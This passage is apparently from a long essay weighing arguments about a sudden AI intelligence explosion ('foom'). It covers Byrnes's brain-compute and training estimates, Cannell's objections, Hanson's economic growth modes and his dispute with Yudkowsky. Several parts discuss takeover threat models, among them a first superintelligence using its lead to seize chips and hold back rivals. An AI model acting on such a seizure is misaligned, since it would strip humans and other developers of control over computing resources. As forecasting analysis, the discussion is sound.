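A 1,000-bit program is only 125 characters, or about three lines of code, but there are about 10<sup>301</sup> strings of that length. Nobody would search them blindly, so the difficulty of finding the right one depends on the clues available, and there can be very few even when the program is short.

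A short program can also take a long time to discover and need an enormous amount of computing. "Copy with small changes, and keep what survives" is a fair description of natural selection, which took billions of years to produce a human brain. LLMs are a more recent example. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a 30-page guide could explain most of how a modern LLM works, yet researchers needed many years to get that far. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

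Byrnes agrees that discovery could be slow, and guesses that the new kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away. His claim that training will take little compute needs separate support, which comes mainly from estimates of how much the brain computes.

### How much the brain computes

Neurons communicate in brief pulses called spikes. One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count how many spikes cross synapses each second and multiply by the number of arithmetic operations needed to reproduce the effect of one:

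operations per second = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike

In his 2023 post, Byrnes started from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who allowed for 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and 1 to 100 operations per spike. Multiplying these ranges gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Byrnes preferred the lower number of synapses and one operation per spike, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a top gaming card at the time, performs 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

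Byrnes thinks even 10<sup>14</sup> is generous, because copying neurons is a wasteful way to get the same result. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which is vastly slower. One programmer's perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo games console needed a computer running at 3 GHz, a thousand times the speed of the console. Rougher imitations that played the same games ran on 25 MHz machines in the 1990s. Byrnes thinks programmers who understood the brain's algorithm might cut the computation needed by a factor of a hundred in this way, though he admits he doesn't justify that number.

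Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written a lot about brains and hardware, objected that graphics cards are badly suited to the job. They reach full speed only when they multiply large, dense tables of numbers, but each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. Most of a card's operations would therefore be multiplications by zero, and Cannell estimated that it would need about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second to match a brain. Moving data is another problem. If each synaptic operation needs a byte from memory, a brain needs 10<sup>14</sup> bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10<sup>12</sup>, so one brain would need a hundred cards.

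| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | RTX 4090 cards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byrnes's ceiling | 10<sup>14</sup> | about 1 |
| Carlsmith's assumptions, lowest to highest | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.1 to 1,200 |
| Cannell's allowance for wasted operations | 10<sup>17</sup> | 1,200 |
| Median of 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 3,600 |

Byrnes replied that a program wouldn't need to store every synapse. He compared people's knowledge with that of LLMs and guessed that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes (GB) of learned information, which an RTX 4090 could read through a hundred times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. That much information wouldn't fit in the card's 24 GB of memory, and the card could read through it only ten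 times a second. Byrnes said the change made little difference because he had left a wide margin. Cannell thought that the more the information was compressed, the more calculation it would take to use. This seems hard to settle without knowing the algorithm.

Byrnes put the chance at 75% that one such gaming computer could run a human-level AI about three years after researchers had widely learned how to build one. The estimate doesn't apply to the first version. His biggest doubt was that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with more computing power.

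### Training on a gaming card

Byrnes cites an estimate that training an LLM could take several hundred million times as much computing as running it for a year. For a human engineer the ratio is about 20, because raising one takes about twenty years. If an AI learned as efficiently as a person and also ran on a single card, it would take little computing to train.

A brain that performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would perform 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> in twenty years. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects training to take less than this, a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Greenblatt roughly estimates 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for a human lifetime. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell (2023) estimates 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>, after allowing for the differences between brains and graphics cards. The last column below assumes a card that performs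 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which the best cards can reach with low-precision arithmetic.

| Training estimate | Operations | Time on one card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thousandth of GPT-4's training | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8 months |
| Twenty years at 10<sup>14</sup> a second | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 years |
| Greenblatt's human lifetime | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 years |
| Cannell's low estimate | 10<sup>24</sup> | 32 years |
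| Cannell's high estimate | 10<sup>26</sup> | 3,200 years |

Byrnes accepts that one card might need many months, but he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre cards and finish in a couple of weeks. At full speed, ten cards would perform 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in two weeks, about a fifth of the twenty-year figure. That could be enough, since children spend a lot of time asleep or learning things an AI could skip. But this assumes a low estimate of the brain's computation, an algorithm that suits the hardware, and a program that learns at least as efficiently as a child. With Cannell's high estimate, the same ten cards would take over 300 years.

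Even so, the middle of this range is cheap by industry standards. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. A university group could afford that much computation if it had the algorithm.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Cannell's larger objection to foom is that brains are already about as efficient as their materials allow. Yudkowsky has written that the brain uses roughly half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell replies that a brain running on 10 watts and performing 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic operations a second uses 10<sup>−13</sup> joules for each. A millionfold improvement would reduce that to 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, which he considers too little for a conventional circuit to do the same work reliably. More exotic circuits might manage it, but they would probably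 be much larger, slower or harder to build.

Cannell makes a similar argument about software. Evolution has tried out neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly arrived at similar solutions, which AI researchers have now rediscovered. Programmers also tend to reach a machine's limits quickly. They were using nearly all of each new games console's capacity within a few years of its release, and no programmer could make a modern game run on a 1977 Atari. Cannell therefore thinks better software is unlikely to bring a sudden gain of several orders of magnitude.

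Hardware would then be the remaining limit. In 2023 Cannell counted fewer than a million high-end AI chips in the world, which together could perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations a day. If training a human-level AI takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations and each further level takes ten times as many, an AI that seized all of these chips couldn't rise even one level within a week. If human-level training takes only 10<sup>24</sup> operations, it could rise nearly three levels in that time. The world has many more chips now, so the same calculation would give a faster rise.

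This is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's belief that a mind could run on far fewer resources than a brain, but Byrnes only needs a program that does about as well as the brain. Even if the brain is efficient, it uses only 20 watts and learns a profession in about twenty years. Energy matters little at this scale because, as Byrnes pointed out to Cannell, a computer that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, less than the minimum wage. Cannell's case against Byrnes therefore rests mostly on the mismatch between brains and graphics cards, which could raise the hardware needed from one card to hundreds or thousands. A large company could still run the program, but someone working in a basement could not.

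### The last thirty person-years

LLMs became useful early because they could imitate human writing. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to develop more like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned Go by playing against itself. He expects it to be useless for a long time, and to look unimpressive next to an LLM until it is almost finished. Once it could reach human understanding on its own, more training would take it further, and its developers could also make it bigger, run it faster and let thousands of copies share what they learned. Byrnes thinks getting from the unimpressive stage to beyond human level will take at most thirty person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs gradually automate AI research, allows millions.

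Byrnes expects fast progress even without recursive self-improvement. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the speed of progress as the effort put into improving an AI, divided by how hard it is to improve. In *AI 2027*, improvement gets harder, but AIs that do research add effort even faster. Byrnes expects improvement to be so easy that ordinary human effort would be enough to make progress fast. In his view, an AI that could do excellent research would speed up progress further, but only after the decisive part was over.

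He challenges anyone who expects a slow rise to name a bottleneck that would let the AI do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency. The first working version might need a thousand times as much computing as a brain, and a rich company would run it on a huge cluster. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also notes that chess and Go programs took many years to get from amateur strength to beating the best players. From AlphaZero's results, he estimates that strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more computing than skilled play.

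Another commenter argued that natural selection works in small steps, so the brain probably combines many innovations, each useful when it appeared. There could be twenty of them, and researchers who had found half might have a decent AI but still need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that a half-finished design could be useful to an animal without doing anything that LLMs can't do already. This explains why the early steps might go unnoticed, but not why the last few should all be easy. He expects them to be easy because he believes the core is simple, and because researchers who understood the outline could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the details.

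Greenblatt estimated a probability of about 3% that a small team with fewer than 32 data-centre cards would take an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. Byrnes allows up to two years for this change, so the estimate applies to only part of his forecast.

Cheap training also makes it harder for one project to keep its lead. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method became known. He still thinks one system would probably win, because the first could use its head start to take over chips and hold back rivals. His scenario, like Yudkowsky's, requires a very fast rise or a well-kept secret.

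### Why has nobody found it yet?

Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, and Byrnes concedes that very profitable ideas seldom go unnoticed for years. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, which are weak comparisons because nobody was spending billions to find them. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a better example. It remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes wrote that even billions of dollars might not have been enough to solve it, and that the proof could still turn out to be simple, like many that look elegant in hindsight.

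Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

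Byrnes can no longer use the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved however much money was spent on it. Companies spent most of the money on AI in general, but this still produced a tool that helped solve the problem. If a simple learning algorithm exists, the same tool could help find it.

His underlying point still holds, though. A proof existed throughout the 167 years in which nobody found one, so the failure to find it was poor evidence that there was nothing to find. Experts also misjudged how close it was. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve this or any other unsolved Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

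The proof doesn't support his hope of simplicity. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, much shorter proofs were possible, although 900 pages is still far from elegant. In any case, the length of a proof about prime numbers is almost no evidence about the length of the brain's algorithm.

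The result fits less well with his view of LLMs. In 2025 he expected them to help find the new algorithm only as tools, like Google or a programming library. Marcus stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that Alpöge guided the work for months and that Claude couldn't have done it alone. But *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) notes that Alpöge also credits Claude with a crucial idea late in the argument, which is not something a search engine supplies. Finding a learning algorithm is a different kind of problem, because researchers can't confirm a candidate line by line and have to train it to see whether it works. Still, it now seems more likely that LLMs will do a substantial share of the search, which would favour the companies with the best LLMs over an obscure small team.

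Byrnes said in 2025 that he wouldn't much mind being wrong about who finds the algorithm, because he worries about what happens afterwards. That is reasonable for someone working on safety, but being wrong about who finds it matters more for a forecast that the discovery will be local and take everyone by surprise.

### Language models might get there first

If LLMs become superintelligent first, they would already have changed the world by the time a cheaper algorithm arrived. Byrnes wrote that LLMs would never become superintelligent, "not soon, not ever", but chose not to argue the point in his post. Greenblatt disagreed. He estimated that if AI fully automates AI research before 2035, there is a 65% chance that LLMs will be the main route to it.

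In early 2026 Byrnes explained his reasons. An LLM keeps most of its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training sets, but it has to keep any new idea it has during use in its context window, the limited text it can work with at one time. People have built new concepts on earlier ones for thousands of years, and Byrnes doubts that millions of LLMs in a sealed box could do the same, even given that long. He thinks training them on their own conclusions wouldn't solve the problem, because they would lock in their mistakes and gradually get worse. He also said that LLMs had become more capable than he would have guessed, and he dropped the word "plateau", which he had used earlier, because they clearly keep improving at many things.

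LLMs have improved since then at handling the unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules and goals of new environments by exploring them without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. These scores are evidence against the idea that LLMs can cope only with what resembles their training data. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether they can build up a new field of knowledge over years, which is now the main thing Byrnes says they can't do.

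In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) repeats his view of the cortex, that the secret of human intelligence is a fairly uniform learning algorithm that is different from LLMs and more powerful. He copied the passage from the previous year's review with minor updates, so it shows that he still holds the view but adds no new argument for it.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, takes a middle position on how new an approach human-level AI would need. It argues that because the brain is a neural network, the successor to LLMs is likely to be one too, and will probably use deep learning, the many-layered networks on which LLMs already depend. Byrnes could then be right that an important idea is missing, but the companies that already have the chips, engineers and LLMs would be best placed to use it.

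## Hanson's case that growth comes from many small, shared innovations

Hanson thinks progress comes mostly from a huge number of small improvements by different people. In his view, a project that keeps its improvements secret gives up the customers, money and feedback that would help it make further improvements. Yudkowsky and Byrnes both expect one project to find something decisive and leave everyone else behind, but Hanson thinks innovation almost never works that way.

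### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson opened his November 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky by describing an imaginary company called UberTool. Sometimes tool A helps improve tool B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A, so the whole set improves quickly for a while. UberTool believes it has found a set that does this extraordinarily well. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements for its own tools, until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

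Such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. Hanson counted at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate. Neither he nor Yudkowsky thought an ordinary toolmaker could cause such a change. Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need something on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and that even farming was too low a standard.

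The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make people better at their work, including building tools. He then led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In a famous 1968 demonstration, the team showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools don't seem to have made the team dramatically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

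Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. A good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools.

In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (2008), Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason. A word processor saves a writer from retyping pages, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and no software could improve the parts of the brain that do this. Suppose Engelbart expected his tools to make people 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into retyping. The real gain would then be 2%, far too small to sustain a cycle in which better tools help people build still better ones.

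Engelbart's team also got most of its technical progress from outside, such as from companies that made better chips. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own people 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%. But if its people became a hundred times as productive, its overall progress would roughly double, and if they became a thousand times as productive, it would be eleven times as fast. Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the firm's own work can replace what it now gets from others.

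Yudkowsky concluded that a system heading for foom must itself do as much as possible of the work behind its progress. He thought nanotechnology might make this easier, because its machines could make their own parts and solar cells. Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, since his team had neither a large community behind it nor any way to improve its members' brains. But Yudkowsky's reply makes his own prediction harder to fulfil, because an AI that still needs other companies' chips, electricity and factories is partly in Engelbart's position, however well it can rewrite its own code.

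### Why Hanson expects no master insight

After the Jane Street debate in 2011, Hanson gave five reasons for thinking that powerful insights into the design of minds are rare. He began with research on innovation in general, which he said finds that most of the value comes from many small innovations. Widely useful innovations are rarer, and they usually need many smaller ones to support them. Intelligence helps with practically every mental task, so an idea that suddenly improved all of it would need to be about as widely useful as an idea can be.

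Hanson had mocked the alternative a few weeks earlier in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), which Arjun Panickssery reprinted in *Our Future*, a collection of Hanson's posts. In the post, somebody discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to become healthier, richer and better at improving the theory, and can soon conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" covers many separate qualities. Hanson thinks "intelligent" is similar. A person or company is intelligent if it does many mental tasks well, and there is generally no quick way to improve at all of them.

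The parody is effective, but it assumes there is no general ability to learn, such as the one Byrnes attributes to the cortex. A better general learning algorithm would improve many abilities together. Hanson responded to this idea in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), writing that a project could become much better at learning only by getting better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. This was a claim about how minds work, and he offered little evidence for it beyond his experience in AI.

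Hanson's second reason came from history. Whatever first set humans apart didn't immediately let them support a larger population, but it made that capacity grow faster. He thought the same was true of farming and industry, and that all three speeded up growth mainly by spreading innovations better. In *A History Of Foom* (2013) he suggested how:

- Early humans could copy one another's behavior reliably enough for useful habits to accumulate.
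- Farmers had long trade routes for seeds and animals. A buyer of improved seeds got the benefit without having to learn how anyone had bred them.
- At the start of the industrial revolution, farmers who ran small experiments reported the results through societies and journals, and networks of specialists later did the same for machines.

If this is right, a project that works in secret cuts itself off from the exchange of innovations that drove all the earlier jumps in growth. But AIs might get the same benefit without sharing with outsiders. A company that runs a million copies of a program could spread each discovery among them almost at once and keep it from everyone else. Hanson himself gave the copying of whole minds as an example of a better way to spread innovations, and one owner could hold all the copies.

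Hanson also cited older AI researchers, who thought that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones. In his own nine years in the field, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. This is fair evidence about the ideas people had tried, but none of those ideas had produced anything close to human intelligence, so their similarity is weak evidence about one that would.

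Hanson's fourth reason was Lenat's experience with EURISKO. Hanson concluded from it that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn, but he admitted that Cyc, the enormous store of knowledge Lenat built next, still didn't learn fast.

Finally, Hanson thought most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. Recent successes, such as IBM's Watson program winning the quiz show Jeopardy!, owed more to combining many small contributions than to new architecture. This fits Greenblatt's suggestion that the first powerful AI would need a rich company's computers.

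Hanson concluded that superintelligent machines would get their abilities mainly from vast amounts of content and computing power, and comparatively little from general design. In 2014 he estimated that a system able to innovate across a wide range of tasks would need better versions of thousands of modules, the parts that each handle some kind of mental work. He thought this was far too much for a project the size of the one that built the first nuclear weapons.

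Large language models depend on content for nearly everything they can do, as Hanson expected, but a fairly short training program extracted that content from text, so nobody had to build it one module at a time. In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson accepted that the new systems were evidence that architecture substantially influences performance, though he didn't think its influence was obviously greater than in most earlier AI. He had better support for his observations that the best systems were only slightly better than the second and third best, and that they had done practically nothing to improve themselves.

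### How unequal innovations are

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it arrives in a few large pieces. His 2018 post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* responded to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used no human knowledge of the game and played better as a result. Yudkowsky had argued that AlphaGo Zero seemed to fit his view of AI much better than Hanson's. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are. He added that two AI advances in a row as large as AlphaGo Zero would be stronger evidence.

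Hanson also proposed a test using citations. Researchers had counted the citations to each paper in a field and divided by the field's average. In most fields the results followed nearly the same curve, roughly a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the numbers form a bell curve. Hanson argued that if machine learning advanced in unusually big steps, its papers' citation counts should be unusually unequal. He expected they weren't, but had not checked.

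Even if every field has the same distribution, all of them could be very lumpy. *Lumpiness*, an entry on a wiki about AI, includes this objection, along with the question of whether foom would even need AI to be lumpier than other fields. A lognormal distribution can be fairly even or extremely uneven, depending on its spread. The first column below shows the spread by comparing an innovation at the 84th percentile with the median one.

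| Value of an innovation better than 84% of the others | Share of all value in the top 10% | Share in the top 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 times the median | 39% | 9% |
| 7.4 times the median | 76% | 37% |
| 20 times the median | 96% | 75% |

In the first row, most of the value comes from many smaller innovations, but in the last row, 1% of innovations account for three quarters of it. Hanson referred to a "vast literature" to support his view but gave no figures for how economic value is distributed across innovations, so it isn't clear which row is closest to the truth.

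He also mentioned that his test might be flawed because citations might reflect only an advance's rank in its field, not its size. He thought this would be surprising, but it seems quite possible, since a researcher will usually cite the main paper on a subject whether it was slightly or vastly better than the next one. In the same post, he suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

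Small innovations can also add up to a sudden change. A reader of the post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which combined many separate improvements. None of them would have produced an explosion alone, but together they produced one equal to 22,000 tons of TNT. *Lumpiness* likewise describes an AI that hardly improves until somebody adds the last missing part.

Hanson wrote in 2014 that he could see how the gains from emulating human brains might come suddenly, because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful. He didn't think this applied to ordinary software, because an improvement is normally useful by itself and its inventors sell it. Byrnes, however, expects brain-like AI to be useless until it is nearly finished. If Byrnes is right, Hanson's evidence about the size of individual innovations wouldn't rule out a sudden jump. It would still count against a jump confined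 to one team, since several teams with most of the parts could be close to the same threshold.

### Two million years of growth

Hanson thought growth came from many small innovations, but he didn't expect it to be slow. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes the history of the world economy as a series of growth modes, long eras that each had a roughly steady growth rate. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

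Nobody measured output in prehistoric times, so Hanson relied mainly on estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long had made from population. Population is a reasonable guide to output for most of history, because people lived close to subsistence and more output mostly meant more people. Hanson's series had 54 points, each expressed as a multiple of the output needed to keep one person at subsistence level. A curve with three growth modes fitted it with an average error of 1.7%.

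| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with the previous mode | Output multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times | 480 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times | 190 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times | at least 590 |

The last column compares output at the end of each era with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. The first row describes the largest animal brains rather than output. Hanson included it because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until brains had evolved to about human size.

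It may seem odd that industry began to dominate only in 2020. The date follows from the formula Hanson used to combine an old mode, x, with a new one, y:

total output = (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>

When a is 1, the two outputs add up. When a is large, the total follows whichever mode is bigger, and the economy switches sharply from one to the other. When a is just above zero, the change is very gradual. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation was that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labor, while industry and farming complemented each other. The low value for industry implies that the economy of 2000, which doubled about every fifteen years, was still in the middle of a long transition.

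If the next mode is faster than industry by the same factor as one of the earlier jumps, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on the jump. Hanson was less sure when this would start, and most of his methods gave dates in the second half of this century or later. In his example, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and growth in the first year is 6% higher than usual, so a rate of 3% becomes about 3.2%. Within six years the economy has multiplied by more than it had in the previous two million years. He called these results "fantastic", but said correct predictions of the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic at the time.

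### How much three transitions can tell us

An obvious criticism is that three jumps, one of them in the size of animal brains, are too few to extrapolate from. Hanson's own results also show that the forecast depends heavily on small choices. He tried adding up four exponential modes, one of which bridged the gap between farming and industry. This fitted nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but gave possible doubling times of about three weeks, five weeks, one year and four years. When he announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of another version of the paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

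Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next hundred years. The four-mode model predicted that output would multiply by 35, and it actually multiplied by 37. The three-mode model, which he preferred, predicted 22. It had put the change to industry forty years too late, although it estimated almost the same final doubling time as before.

Hanson used only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and half a million around 750,000 BC. That increase is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or about one every 220,000 years. The fitted doubling time for foraging is 224,000 years, so it depends almost entirely on these two estimates.

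Another problem is that the most recent mode hasn't fully arrived. Halfway through a transition, the formula gives a growth rate midway between the old and new ones. Since farming growth was close to zero, the world economy should have been doubling about every twelve or thirteen years in 2020, and slightly faster now. At the current growth rate, it doubles every 23 years. Official statistics miss some of the value of new products, but they would have to miss nearly half of all growth to explain the difference. Starting from 23 years instead of 6.3, the same three jumps suggest a next doubling time of five to nine weeks. That is still very fast, so the forecast depends less on this error than on assuming another jump of the usual size.

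Other researchers doubt that growth comes in steady modes. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* discusses one alternative, that until the twentieth century the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to output. Growth would then have been one long acceleration, with no separate jumps to count. Hanson had tried a simple curve of this kind, but its average error was 10% and it reached infinity in 2004.

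Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) found that productivity, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital, tends to rise by equal amounts rather than equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 each year, for example, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year once it reaches 200. In Philippon's account, the yearly increase became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and noted that professional forecasts also follow it.

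Philippon's account makes Hanson's count of the jumps look less natural, because it has three within the past four centuries where Hanson has a single slow transition to industry. It doesn't directly refute Hanson, since total output also depends on population and capital. Both agree that growth can shift upward after a long steady period, but only Hanson's division of history makes each new mode more than a hundred times faster than the last.

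Hanson replies to such criticism that he never claimed to have found a law. In 2013 he wrote that the transitions offer a "useful, if weak" starting point for estimating how often such events happen, what causes them and how unequal the gains are. He argued that dozens of factors had become more or less important to growth over a few million years, but growth had suddenly and permanently sped up only three times. The ability of AIs to redesign themselves would be one more factor, so he wanted a particular reason to think it would have such a rare effect. That is a sensible request, but if the pattern is only a weak starting point, it supports the claim that growth might speed up enormously much better than the claim that the economy will double every two weeks.

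### Fast growth without a single winner

Hanson's model covers only world totals, not individual firms or countries, so it can't show whether one project will capture the gains. His argument on that question rests on separate evidence.

Soon after he described UberTool, Hanson listed conditions that help the best competitor pull far ahead of the rest. Competitors may start with very unequal resources, one win may make the next one easier, or quality may depend on a few crucial choices. The gap shrinks when information leaks out, when competitors share technical standards, and when they have to buy parts from one another. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some of his own, including how quickly a competitor can turn what it produces into improvements to itself. He said he focused mostly on this, so he and Hanson gave very different weights to nearly the same list.

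Hanson thinks the gains from big innovations have become less unequal over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but latecomers to farming and industry could still gain a lot. He attributes the change mainly to information leaking more easily. In 2014 he imagined someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and would involve iron and coal. That person might picture a single blacksmith forging an industry and using it to rule the town, but industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

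Whether industry's gains were local depends on whether one looks at people, firms, countries or continents. No single workshop took over the world, but European countries industrialized early and came to rule much of it. Hanson's history is therefore good evidence against a single workshop taking over, but weaker evidence against a small group of companies or one country doing so.

At Jane Street, Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed whether a small advantage would be enough to dominate a market. Yudkowsky mentioned researcher Carl Shulman's argument that a company whose brain emulations ran 10% faster would soon control the whole market. But he also recalled a study of factories in which productivity varied by a factor of five and the less efficient ones took ten years to go out of business. Hanson said that products differ in many ways, so even being twice as good at one thing is often not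 a big advantage. Yudkowsky conceded the point "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient."

*How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) deals with whether tasks, rather than innovations, come in large lumps. It discusses a report in which Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many specialized services from separate firms, with no one system in charge. Critics such as Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo expected a single general system to work better eventually, partly because machine learning systems trained on a whole task tend to beat those assembled from parts. Hanson compared this expectation to Marx's belief that capitalism would leave a few enormous firms in control. Economists have since found that firms do tasks themselves when the work needs close coordination or is hard to put into a contract, and that otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

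The critics have the better case on specialization so far, because one language model can now translate, write code and answer questions about law. But several companies sell such models, and a preference for general systems doesn't make any one system dominant.

Hanson's evidence that the change would take years is weaker than his evidence that many people would share it. In his example of a transition in the 2040s, he assumed that the new mode would blend with the old one as gradually as industry had with farming. World growth would then take about seven years to go from its first noticeable rise to nine tenths of the new rate. If the transition were as sharp as the arrival of farming, his formula gives about fifteen weeks. Two past transitions give little reason to be confident that the next one will resemble the slower of them. A global transition could therefore be very sudden even if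 nobody were far ahead of the others.

Hanson restated his position in *AI Risk, Again* (2023), a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition of roughly ten years within the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. He considered AI the most likely cause, and thought an even faster growth mode might follow within a year or two. As evidence that such speeds are possible, he noted that a fully automated factory can already produce goods worth as much as the factory itself in a few months. He expected ten years to be plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal AI systems that didn't do what their owners wanted.

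That was in March 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI, and "the next few centuries" already looks very cautious. But his objection to foom doesn't depend on that date. He still argued that one small venture could outgrow the world only through a powerful innovation that nobody else could use. He added that its system would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems and pursue its own plans.

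In the same post, Hanson conceded that, in a sense, the human, farming and industrial revolutions each probably began with a single underlying innovation. But he said these were the three biggest innovations in human history, and that in each case large parts of the existing world began growing faster together. He agreed that foom was logically possible and that nothing we know rules it out, but he was disappointed that so many people thought it likely when it was so far from anything that had happened before.

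## What evidence an extreme prediction needs

Hanson and Yudkowsky knew the same history and agreed that foom was possible, so much of their dispute was about method. They disagreed about how improbable a prediction of foom is before anyone argues for it, and about what kind of argument could make it credible.

Bayesian reasoning combines these questions in one calculation. A person starts with a prior, the probability that a claim is true before considering the new evidence. They then multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that foom has a prior of 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Reaching even odds would take evidence about 10,000 times more likely if foom is coming than if it isn't.

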